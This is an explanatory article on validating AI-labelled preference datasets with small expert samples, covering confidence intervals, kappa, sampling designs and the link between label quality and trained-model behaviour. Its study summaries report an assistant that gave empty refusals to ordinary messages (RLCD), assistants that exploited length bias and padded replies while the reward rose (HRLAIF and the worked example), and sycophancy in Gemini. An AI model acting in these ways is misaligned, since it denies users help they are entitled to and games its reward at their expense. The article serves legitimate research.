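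| Wang and colleagues | Value that an option reflects | 200 scenarios | Annotators who saw the labels | 98.29% confirmed; 97.23% agreement among annotators | Random sample of scenarios |
| *UltraFeedback* | Better general response, or a tie | 400 pairs, 100 from its own test set | Three independent annotators | 59.7% average raw agreement; 68.6% with the majority | Random samples from four test sets |
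| Szymanski and colleagues | Better specialist response | 25 instructions in each of two fields | Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists | 68% raw agreement in dietetics; 64% in mental health | Two responses to each instruction |
| Vu and colleagues | Scores for therapist skills | 35 conversations | Two therapists | Intraclass correlation of 0.45 between therapists; moderate correlation with two judges | Five conversations from each of seven models |

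## What a small expert sample shows about a large dataset

None of these checks covered more than 400 items, although some of the datasets hold tens of thousands of pairs. But if a developer draws pairs at random from a fixed dataset, the precision of the result depends almost entirely on how many pairs the experts label, rather than on the dataset's size.

### From 200 pairs to 36,653

One of the two therapists in the PsyCoPref check disagreed with the dataset's label on 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%. Another random 200 pairs would probably have given a slightly different percentage. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. Wilson's version, a standard approximation for proportions, is

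$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the sample size and $z$ is 1.96. The result is 10.7% to 20.6%, or about 3,900 to 7,550 of the 36,653 pairs.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, $N$. A correction for sampling without replacement multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which is 0.997 here and would still be 0.95 if the dataset had only 2,000 pairs. Sample size has a much larger effect. Halving the margin takes four times as much expert work, since it would take 800 pairs to narrow the interval to 12.7% to 17.6% at the same 15% rate.

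*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends an exact interval instead. Its upper end is the disagreement rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing 30 or fewer mismatches, and its lower end is the rate at which it would have the same chance of containing 30 or more. For the therapist, the interval is 10.4% to 20.7%. The paper warns against the simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which performs poorly when errors are rare.

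Few developers publish any interval. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Of the 80 rates analysed, 64 came from a subset of the data, and almost all of the rates had very wide intervals.

The first therapist's interval bounds the average disagreement with that therapist. The second therapist disagreed with only 16 labels, for an interval of 5.0% to 12.6%. If the developer wants to claim that no more than 15% of the labels differ from a therapist's own, the sample supports the claim for the second therapist, whose one-sided 95% upper limit is 11.9%, but not for the first, whose limit is 19.8%. The choice of pairs can't easily explain the difference, because both therapists labelled the same pairs. On the 26 pairs where they disagreed with each other, the dataset's label matched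 the second therapist's 20 times (p = 0.009). Neither interval applies to disagreement with a third therapist.

The therapists' average disagreement of 11.5% has an interval of about 8% to 15%. The calculation must use the 200 pairs rather than the 400 judgements because two verdicts on the same pair are not independent. Both therapists rejected 10 of the 200 labels, which gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%, or roughly 1,000 to 3,300 pairs in the full dataset, of which the sample identifies only 10.

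### The uncertainty in kappa

Kappa has a margin of error too. Cohen's original approximation for its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

It treats expected agreement as known, although the developer estimated this from the same sample. For the therapist with 30 mismatches, kappa is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, assuming balanced labels coded by position. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.60 to 0.80, which runs from below Krippendorff's lower threshold to his upper one.

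Kappa becomes less precise when one label dominates, because the formula divides by a smaller number. Raw agreement was 90% in both of the earlier 100-item tables, but the approximate interval for kappa is 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced table and 0.12 to 0.77 in the skewed one.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used an AI judge to score 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Five people rated 73 of the responses and agreed by consensus that nine were sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and none of the other 64. Raw agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.78, but the published 95% interval for kappa was 0.42 to 1.00.

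Cohen's approximation would have given a range of 0.53 to 1.02, but kappa can't exceed 1. Keough used a bootstrap instead. A bootstrap draws 73 responses at random from the original 73, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates kappa, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

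The bootstrap interval depends heavily on the three responses that the judge missed. About 5% of the resamples will contain none of them, and kappa is 1 in those resamples, which explains the upper limit. A bootstrap can only reuse errors already in the sample. If the judge had made no errors on the 73 responses, every resample with both labels would have had a kappa of 1, and the interval would have had zero width. A developer with a perfect result should therefore calculate an exact binomial limit instead.

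The interval also assumes a random sample, but Keough selected responses on which the judge's three votes had differed widely. The 73 responses therefore provide little evidence about those on which the judge was consistent. The raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person. Keough discloses all this and treats the result as a consistency check.

A sample can carry less information than the same number of independent items if some of its items share a prompt. The 8,830 responses answered only 350 prompts, and scores for the same prompt tended to be similar, so Keough estimates that they carry as much information as 1,716 independent responses. In general, the effective sample size is the number of items divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If a developer checked four pairs from each of 50 client messages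 and the correlation was 0.2, the 200 pairs would carry as much information as 125 independent pairs. Drawing pairs one at a time from the full list mostly avoids this loss.

### Rare topics

A sample large enough to validate a dataset as a whole may be far too small to validate the part that matters most. About 2% of PsyCoPref's client messages concern crisis and safety, so a random sample of 200 pairs should contain about four on these topics. Only 231 of the 26,483 messages are about self-harm, so the sample has about a 17% chance of including no self-harm pairs.

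Suppose the therapists agree with the AI label on all four crisis pairs. If the true disagreement rate among crisis pairs is $\theta$, the chance of four agreements in a row is $(1-\theta)^4$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 4$, the limit is 53%, so the labels could be wrong on half the crisis messages even after a perfect result on four pairs.

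To bring the limit below 5%, the therapists have to agree with the label on all of 59 crisis pairs. A simple random sample would need about 2,950 pairs to contain that many. Even then, good labels would often fail the test. If the true disagreement rate were 2%, the therapists would agree on all 59 only 30% of the time. Using a larger sample and allowing a few mismatches gives good labels a better chance of passing.

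| Crisis pairs labelled | Mismatches allowed for a 5% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% |

A 5% limit is also unrealistic for overall preferences, on which the two therapists disagreed with each other 13% of the time. It would make more sense for a specific and serious error, such as preferring a reply that encourages self-harm over one that doesn't, because therapists should agree much more closely about such errors.

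### Oversampling and reweighting

A developer can get enough crisis pairs by dividing the dataset into groups, called strata, and sampling the crisis group more heavily. Suppose therapists label 60 crisis pairs and 140 others. They disagree with 12 of the crisis labels (20%) and 21 of the others (15%). The interval for the crisis disagreement rate is 12% to 32%, which is wide but far more useful than one based on four pairs.

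The plain average of 16.5% overstates disagreement in the dataset because the sample contains too many crisis pairs. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset, as in the cancer study, gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 15% = 15.1%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of pairs sampled from group $h$. The margin for the whole dataset is 5.8 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a simple random sample of 200. That is a small price for a usable estimate on crisis messages.

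Stratified sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average and a separate bound for each group, provided that selection within each group is random and the group sizes are known. The developer also has to define the groups before seeing the expert labels, because searching afterwards for the group with the worst agreement will usually find one that looks bad by chance. The bound for crisis pairs covers only messages classified as crisis messages, so it may not cover a message about depression that mentions suicide in its last sentence.

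Keough later took a much better sample, of 1,200 responses, to compare the original judge with three others. It was stratified by severity, type of instruction and model generation, with at least 15 responses per group where possible. Keough could test the weights because the original judge had scored all 8,830 responses. The weighted sample gave a mean sycophancy score of 1.592, compared with 1.597 for the full set. A developer can run the same check with any property known for every pair, such as whether the AI labeller preferred the longer response.

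### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a developer only has to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough to use. Acceptance sampling, which the US military used to check equipment on delivery, is designed for that decision. The developer chooses a sample size and a maximum number of errors, then accepts the batch if the errors in the sample don't exceed that maximum.

For example, a developer might check 200 pairs and accept the batch if there are at most 21 mismatches. A batch with a true disagreement rate of 15% would pass about 4% of the time. Under this rule, the PsyCoPref labels would have passed when checked against the therapist with 16 mismatches but failed against the one with 30.

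The rule can also reject good batches. A batch with a true rate of 10% would fail about 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 7% would fail less than 3% of the time. Developers have to decide in advance how often they are willing to accept a bad batch and how often to reject a good one. A larger sample reduces both risks.

Klie and colleagues found that sequential plans, which let inspectors stop as soon as the result is clear, can need about half as many items as estimating the error rate. They simulated the method on IMDB, a set of 24,799 film-review sentiment labels with a 2.0% error rate. Under their strict standard, a fixed sample needed 682 items and a sequential plan needed 462 on average. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 992. On CoNLL 2003, a dataset of named people, places and organisations with a 6.4% error rate, the sequential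 plan rejected the batch after about 92 items.

Acceptance sampling guarantees that a batch at or above the unacceptable rate will rarely pass. It does not give the probability that an accepted batch is good, because that also depends on how many incoming batches are bad. For example, if every incoming batch is bad, every accepted batch is bad too. The guarantee requires a random sample from each batch and a fixed acceptance rule, so it no longer holds if an inspector keeps adding pairs until the count looks acceptable.

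It suits a developer who produces labels in batches over several months, since each batch gets its own check. For a single dataset, an interval is more informative because it also shows how far the labels are from the limit.

### Sending uncertain pairs to experts

Both methods use the AI labels as they are. Another approach uses only the labels on which the labeller seems confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a statistical guarantee.

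They first needed a measure of confidence, because language models overestimated how often people would agree with them. To simulate up to five annotators, they showed the model up to five labelled examples from each one, asked it to judge the new pair after each set, and averaged its answers. Confidence was low if the simulated annotators disagreed. The developer then chooses a confidence threshold as follows.

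1. Have people label a random calibration sample (500 pairs in the main experiments).
2. Start with a very strict threshold and look only at the calibration pairs that pass it.
3. Count how often the model disagrees with the human majority on those pairs, and calculate the exact upper confidence limit.
4. Lower the threshold in steps, and stop when the limit exceeds the disagreement the developer can tolerate.
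5. Use the last threshold that passed.

The method guarantees, with a stated probability, that agreement on the retained pairs will reach the target. On ChatArena, a set of chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and a 90% chance of reaching it. A series of three models, each passing its uncertain pairs to a stronger one, kept 63.2% of the pairs and reached the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose the threshold from the observed disagreement, without a confidence limit to account for sampling error, agreement reached the target in only 54.4% of the splits.

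The guarantee applies to the average over retained pairs, not to each pair or topic. It holds only if the calibration pairs come from the same population as the pairs the model will label, and if the human labels represent the people the developer cares about.

In the original method, no one labels the pairs that even the strongest model is unsure about. A developer could send these pairs to experts or drop them, but if they are dropped, the claim covers a smaller and easier dataset. If 37% of the PsyCoPref pairs were uncertain, experts would have about 13,500 to label. At four minutes per pair and $60 an hour, this would cost around $54,000.

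Experts may not settle the pairs that the models declined to judge. On such pairs in ChatArena, an average of 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on the others. Money for a third or fourth opinion on a close pair might be better spent on checking dangerous topics, where a confident AI labeller can still be wrong.

### Correcting an average

A small expert sample can also correct a figure calculated from all the AI labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how often the longer reply is better. The AI labeller picks the longer reply in 70% of all pairs. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the labeller picks it in 144 and the experts in 120, so the labeller's rate is 12 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting those 12 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

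This is prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the average of the AI labels on the large dataset, $m$ is the size of the expert sample, $\hat Y_j$ is the AI label for sampled item $j$ and $Y_j$ is the expert's. The estimate is unbiased however poor the AI labels are, as long as the sample is random. Its precision depends mostly on how much the differences $\hat Y_j - Y_j$ vary.

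In the example, suppose the labeller and experts differ on 30 pairs. Only the labeller prefers the longer reply on 27 of them, and only the experts do on the other 3. The corrected estimate then has a margin of 5.1 points. The 120 expert preferences alone would give 60%, with a margin of 6.8 points, so the AI labels add about as much precision as another 150 expert labels.

Adding AI labels with the basic formula can make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone. If the two answers are equally common and the labeller has no overall bias, this happens whenever agreement is below 75%, as it often is for open-ended preferences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version, PPI++, which adjusts how much the AI labels contribute. With the best adjustment, evenly split answers and a very large set of AI labels, the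 variance is multiplied by $1-\kappa^2$. At 88.5% agreement (a kappa of 0.77), 200 expert labels then give the same precision as about 490 would alone. At 70% agreement (a kappa of 0.40), they match only about 240.

Most of these methods assume that the developer fixed the sampling plan in advance. Newer ones let the developer use earlier labels to choose the next item, which is useful when experts are expensive but requires different formulas.

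Dorm and Vesterbacka used prediction-powered inference to evaluate Redpine's search product. Across 179 questions, their AI judge scored answers written with the product as stating 10.0 percentage points more of the required claims than answers based on web search alone (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2). Correcting this estimate with the experts' labels raised it to 15.5 points and widened the interval to −1.9 to 33.0. This interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the product helped across all 179 questions.

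The interval is so wide because the experts labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge's labels showed no difference. Those 88 were nearly half of the 179 questions, so nearly half the result depended on two questions. All three experts also labelled a random core of 22 questions, on which the judge's average gain was 29.9 points and the experts' was 24.9. Applying the basic formula to those 22 alone would give a corrected gain of 5.0 points. The correction needs more labels, since it can move the estimate either down to 5.0 or up to 15.5.

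Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to samples in which some items had a higher chance of selection than others, and to analyses such as regressions. It gives every item an adjusted value:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the AI label and other information. $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the item's chance of being selected. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which requires every $\pi_i$ to be known and greater than zero. A sample restricted to uncertain cases, such as Keough's 73 responses, breaks this rule if confident cases had no chance of being selected, and reweighting cannot fix this.

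*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that averaging uncorrected AI labels gives biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals, even when the labels are very accurate. It also reports that design-based supervised learning with only 25 expert labels produced intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. That is good for so few labels, but it may still fall short of the 95% that researchers usually want.

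Neither method corrects the individual labels. If a developer draws 200 of the 36,653 counselling pairs at random, each pair has about a 1 in 183 chance of being selected. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the first reply is better, and the expert prefers the second. The adjusted value for that pair is 0.8 − 183 × 0.8, or about −146. Such values average out correctly over the whole dataset, but they can't be used as individual training labels.

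In the length example, the developer likewise learns that the AI labeller prefers the longer reply too often by about 12 percentage points, but not which of the other 36,453 labels to reverse. Reversing randomly chosen labels that favour the longer reply, until the rate fell to 58%, would correct the overall rate but add thousands of new errors. Training uses the individual labels, so a developer who wants to improve them has to relabel pairs, change the labeller or train a model to predict the experts' choices, and then check the new labels with a fresh sample.

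### What invalidates the result

These calculations apply to one set of labels from one AI labeller, compared with particular experts. If the labeller changes, which can happen without anyone noticing, the old result no longer applies. Keough's program was set to switch to an older Gemini model when it ran out of quota, and another script used a third model, but neither recorded which model had scored each response. Keough searched the scores for a sudden change and found none, which he calls weak evidence. Logging the model version and prompt with every label would avoid the problem.

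A developer can often test a new labeller without paying the experts again. The experts' preferences don't depend on which model labelled a pair, so the new labeller can label the same 200 pairs. PsyCoPref is harder to recheck this way because GPT-4o's scores also determined which pairs entered the dataset. A new labeller would select different pairs, and the old sample would not represent them.

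New client messages or replies from new models also fall outside the sampled dataset. Jung and colleagues tested a change of models by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and applying the threshold to responses from another. Agreement still reached the target in more than 90% of runs, which suggests that a moderate change in the response models may do little harm. But both groups of responses came from the same collection of conversations, so the result is not good evidence that a threshold set on general chat would work for counselling.

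Tuning a prompt on the test sample inflates its measured agreement with the experts. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 200 pairs, each with a true agreement rate of 85%. If their errors were independent, the best would score nearly 90% by luck. In practice the errors will overlap, so the effect should be smaller, but the usual confidence interval doesn't account for it.

The standard of comparison depends on the experts. A psychiatrist who looks first for signs of psychosis might reject labels that both therapists accepted. The 200 pairs would still be a valid random sample, so a developer can have new experts label the same pairs and then calculate a new interval. If at least three experts label each pair, the developer could also report how much the result depends on which expert is used as the standard.

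## Whether label agreement predicts the behaviour of the trained model

Models trained on two sets of preference labels with the same kappa can behave very differently. Kappa depends on how many labels are wrong, but a model can also learn any pattern in the errors.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of counselling replies, and experts agree on which reply in each pair is better. The better reply is longer in 9,000 pairs and shorter in 1,000. One AI labeller mislabels 1,000 pairs at random. Another mislabels exactly the 1,000 pairs in which the better reply is shorter.

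| | Random errors | Errors where the worse reply is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with experts | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa, coded by position | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct labels where the better reply is longer | 90% | 100% |
| Correct labels where the better reply is shorter | 90% | 0% |

Suppose a reward model scores replies only on quality and length. In the first set of labels, the better reply wins nine times in ten whatever its length, so the reward model learns to score quality and ignore length. In the second set, the longer reply always wins, so the reward model can fit every label using length alone, without learning to score quality.

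If a developer tested each reward model on new labels from the same labeller, the first would match about 90% of them and the second would match all of them, so the developer would rank the models in the wrong order.

The pattern doesn't have to be this extreme. If the better reply were shorter in 2,000 pairs and the labeller got half of those wrong, agreement would still be 90% and kappa 0.80. But the labels in those pairs would be split evenly between the better reply and the longer one, so the reward model would learn to give length as much weight as quality.

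### Why random errors do less harm

Let $p$ be the probability that experts prefer the first reply in a pair. If an AI labeller reverses each preference with probability $f$, regardless of what the replies contain, the probability that its label favours the first reply is

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a random fraction $f$ of the labels is reversed, each preference's distance from 50% shrinks by the factor $1-2f$, but the preferred response stays the same as long as $f$ is below one half. With 10% of labels reversed, an 80% preference becomes a 74% preference. The developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more labels, about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many for close pairs, or 1.56 times as many when $f$ is 0.1.

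Raw agreement with the experts' labels is $1-f$ in this case, so kappa coded by position is $2(1-f)-1 = 1-2f$, which is the same factor. If errors are random, a kappa of 0.80 therefore means that 80% of the preference signal remains. Kappa can't be read this way when errors follow a pattern.

Besides requiring more data, random errors shrink the differences between reward scores. A reward model fitted to clean labels would score a reply 4.6 points above its alternative if experts prefer it 99% of the time, and 1.4 points above if they prefer it 80% of the time. With 10% random errors, those gaps fall to 2.1 and 1.0. The order stays the same, but the reward model distinguishes less sharply between a serious failing and a minor one.

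### The original argument about human annotators

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) made this argument about human labels used to train text classifiers. Researchers in the field widely treated Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data, but that guarantee depended on disagreement being random.

To test the assumption, they simulated 3,000 items in which one feature helped predict which of five labels was correct. They then added errors to imitate a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items, and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored each test twice, against the coder's labels and against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 amounts of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and eight strengths of relationship between the feature and the labels.

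When the errors were random, the network was more accurate against the true labels than against the coder's, because it mostly hadn't learned the mistakes. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy against the coder's labels was then misleadingly high at low kappas. This problem began at a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the true label best, but at more than 0.8 when it predicted the label worst.

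Real preferences depend on more than the single five-value feature used in the simulation. But the difference in quality between two decent replies may well be hard to detect, which would resemble the simulation's weak relationships, where even a kappa above 0.8 gave no protection.

### What happened when researchers trained the models

Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether better agreement leads to a better assistant. They had a model label the same pairs of summaries with two prompts. When they asked only which summary was better, the model's labels matched human preferences 76.1% of the time. Defining a good summary and asking the model to reason first raised agreement to 78.0%. They then trained an assistant on each set of labels. People preferred summaries from the assistant trained on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

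That is a noticeable improvement for 1.9 points of agreement, but Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two assistants. The longer prompt may also have changed which pairs the labeller got wrong, as well as how many.

A second comparison in the same paper produced a different result. It replaced the large labeller with a much smaller model, using the same prompt, and also included an assistant trained on human labels.

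| Source of the summary labels | Labels' agreement with humans | Reward model's agreement with humans | People preferred the trained assistant to the starting one | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI labeller | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Small AI labeller | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| Humans | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

Agreement was more than 15 points lower with the small labeller, but the assistant was almost as good. The difference between 71% and 68% was not statistically significant and disappeared after adjustment for length.

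The small labeller's errors may have been closer to random. It chose the same position on 56% of pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped, compared with 18% for the large one. Averaging the two orders turns a choice based on position into a label near 50/50, which gives the reward model little information but doesn't push it towards worse summaries.

### Accurate reward models and good assistants

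In the two-prompt experiment, the more accurate reward model produced the worse assistant. It was trained on labels from the simple prompt and matched 77.9% of held-out human preferences, compared with 74.2% for the other reward model. Human labels also gave more accurate reward models than AI labels on all three of the paper's tasks, but the assistants trained on AI labels did about as well on summaries and dialogue, and better on harmlessness. People judged 88% of their replies harmless, compared with 76% for assistants trained on human labels.

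The human-trained reward models had an advantage in these tests because their training and test labels came from the same source. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

A reward model's accuracy only measures whether the better reply gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. A reward model that scores two replies 2.0 and 1.0 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, but the second pushes the assistant much less towards the better reply, unless the training method rescales the scores. Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, although an assistant in training will produce some kinds of reply far more often than others.

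### Below-chance agreement in RLCD

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) found a case where label agreement would have been a poor guide to the trained model's behaviour. They used two versions of LLaMA (7 billion and 30 billion parameters) to label pairs of replies for harmlessness, then trained a preference model, which does the same job as a reward model, on each set of labels. The preference models agreed with human labels 35.6% and 45.7% of the time, for position-coded kappas of −0.29 and −0.09.

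The assistant trained with the larger labeller was reasonably good at avoiding harm, judging by the outputs that Yang and colleagues inspected, although a developer who saw those figures would probably have discarded both labellers' work. The assistant trained with the smaller labeller turned out badly. Yang and colleagues note that the human labels may also contain errors or biases. The AI labeller's instructions called for some helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the AI and human labels may not have measured quite the same thing.

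The team then added worked examples to the larger labeller's prompt, which raised the preference model's agreement to 57.0%. The resulting assistant gave the same empty reply to all sorts of messages, a failure that agreement on harmlessness could not have revealed. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, for example, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which dealt only with harmlessness, had outweighed the instruction to be helpful.

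Agreement predicted the trained model's behaviour better in their main comparison. Their method prompts a model for one harmless reply and one harmful reply, then labels the harmless one as better without using a judge. Preference models trained on these labels agreed with humans 52.4% of the time at the smaller size and 55.9% at the larger. People rated the resulting assistants as less harmful than those trained on ordinary AI labels, clearly at the smaller size but only slightly at the larger.

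These models are small and old, and the case against agreement as a predictor relies partly on the researchers' reading of sample outputs. Below-chance agreement should still prompt a developer to look for a fault in the labels, though it could also mean that the human labels measure something else.

### Errors among close candidates

An assistant can improve only if the reward model can tell its better replies from its slightly worse ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a simple version of this task. For each of 5,000 prompts from the website Chatbot Arena, GPT-5 scored four replies from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring reply won. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

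$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best reply} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

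Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts got poor replies from every model, and a judge that scores all of those replies low will correlate with the reference even if it can't distinguish between them. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also gave the same score to both replies in about two thirds of pairs.

Preference labels avoid the first problem because both replies answer the same prompt. Comparing the replies directly, instead of scoring them separately, also reduces ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

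Raw agreement on preference pairs can hide errors among close candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the judge was right on 98.2% of the untied pairs that included it, but on only 67.6% of untied pairs of similar replies. At those rates, a sample with two thirds easy pairs and one third close ones would give 88% agreement, almost the same as the therapists' agreement with PsyCoPref. The PsyCoPref figure alone doesn't show whether it came from such a mix.

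Newer judges can do considerably better. GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% recovery on a sample of 500 of the prompts. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them against new human judgements, and did not train any models. The study is therefore good evidence about choosing between finished replies, but only indirect evidence about training.

### How training moves away from the labelled pairs

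Experts check pairs of replies that existed before training. Training then changes the assistant's replies, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in the expert sample.

In the worked example, the second AI labeller always preferred the longer reply. An assistant trained on its labels may improve at first, since longer replies were better in 90% of the original pairs. But padding gets the same reward as useful detail and is easier to produce. Once length is unrelated to quality, the reward model will prefer the better of two replies only half the time. If experts labelled the new pairs, the same labeller's kappa would be 0 instead of 0.80.

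Training can also magnify a small bias. If an assistant's possible replies are about equally good, even a slight reward for length will make the longest one score highest every time. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stops improving or falls.

In *HRLAIF*, a study from Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label replies to 18,500 prompts, and human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category. The labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, well-presented replies whether or not the answer was correct.

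The team then trained an assistant on these labels and tested it on 240 new prompts. Evaluators compared its replies with those of the starting model and separately decided whether each reply was satisfactory.

| Assistant | Satisfactory replies | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | – |
| Early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
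| Late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Middle of training, with improved labels | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Halfway through training, people preferred the assistant's replies to the starting model's but found fewer of them satisfactory. Many of the preferred replies added explanation to answers that were already correct. In other cases, the extra detail introduced errors. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line, while the trained assistant added several more lines and an inaccurate description of the poem.

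The fall of 4.6 points is only 11 of the 240 prompts, so it could partly be chance. Benchmark results are firmer evidence. The average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

To improve the labels, the team checked mathematics and multiple-choice replies against reference answers before comparing their reasoning. This raised label accuracy to at least 80% in both categories, and the benchmark average after 360 steps was 47.3, the same as before training. But the two reward models matched held-out AI labels at almost the same rate, 85.0% and 85.7%. PsyCoPref's reward models were tested in the same way.

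However, a developer can't assume that the assistant will get worse only where its labels were worst. The share of satisfactory replies to mathematics prompts didn't change under the original labels, even though those labels were barely better than chance. The largest falls were in classifying text and extracting information from it, with 20 test prompts in each category.

Most developers limit how far the assistant can move. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to maximise

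$$(1-\beta)\,r - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps replies closer to the kind the experts saw, but it doesn't correct a reward that points in the wrong direction. Even with it, the trained assistants often added unnecessary symbols to the end of their summaries, which the team removed before showing them to people.

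The same team also had the small AI labeller score replies directly during training, without a reward model. People preferred the resulting assistant to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because a fixed reward model goes out of date as the assistant changes. Direct scoring avoids this but keeps any bias in the AI labeller.

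### Checks on the trained model

Experts can check this most directly by comparing the trained assistant with the model it started from, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should also record whether each reply is acceptable on its own, because *HRLAIF*'s win rate alone would have hidden the fall in satisfactory replies. With 200 comparisons and no ties, experts would have to prefer the new assistant at least 115 times for the developer to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level. Detecting a true preference of 55% would usually take nearly 800 comparisons.

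This check shows whether training helped overall, but a bad result may have causes other than the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, a developer can train two assistants in the same way except for the labels, as Lee and colleagues did. Small models are cheaper to train, but a larger model may respond differently to the same errors.

Experts should also label a new set of difficult pairs. Landesberg recommends testing judges on candidates as similar to one another as those they will compare in use. For a reward model, these are pairs of replies from the partly trained assistant, including pairs with nearly equal rewards. If experts agree with the reward model on 88% of the original pairs but only 60% of the new ones, further training is likely to do little good and may do harm. The developer can repeat the check at several points in training and stop when the experts no longer see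 improvement in the replies, even if the reward is still rising.

The developer can check the original expert sample for patterned errors by separating the pairs where experts preferred the longer reply from those where they preferred the shorter one. In a sample of 200 pairs from the worked example, experts would prefer the shorter reply in about 20. The first labeller would get about two of these wrong, and the second would get all of them wrong. The same comparison works for topic, formatting, the model that wrote the reply, or any other feature a reward model could detect.

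Small samples will miss weaker patterns. If a labeller were wrong on 14 of 140 pairs where experts preferred the longer reply (10%) and on 12 of the other 60 (20%), the difference could still be due to chance, even though the second error rate is twice the first.

Reidsma and Carletta suggested looking only at the items on which two labellers disagree and testing whether one labeller's choice predicts the other's. This can expose patterns when there are several categories, but it doesn't work for preferences without ties, because one labeller must have chosen the first reply and the other the second.

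They also recommend simulating any pattern a developer suspects and measuring its effect, which carries over well here. A developer could take pairs with trusted labels, reverse 10% of the labels at random in one copy and 10% in favour of longer replies in another, and train a small reward model on each. Comparing the two models on pairs where the better reply is shorter would show how much damage the bias towards longer replies does at the same kappa.
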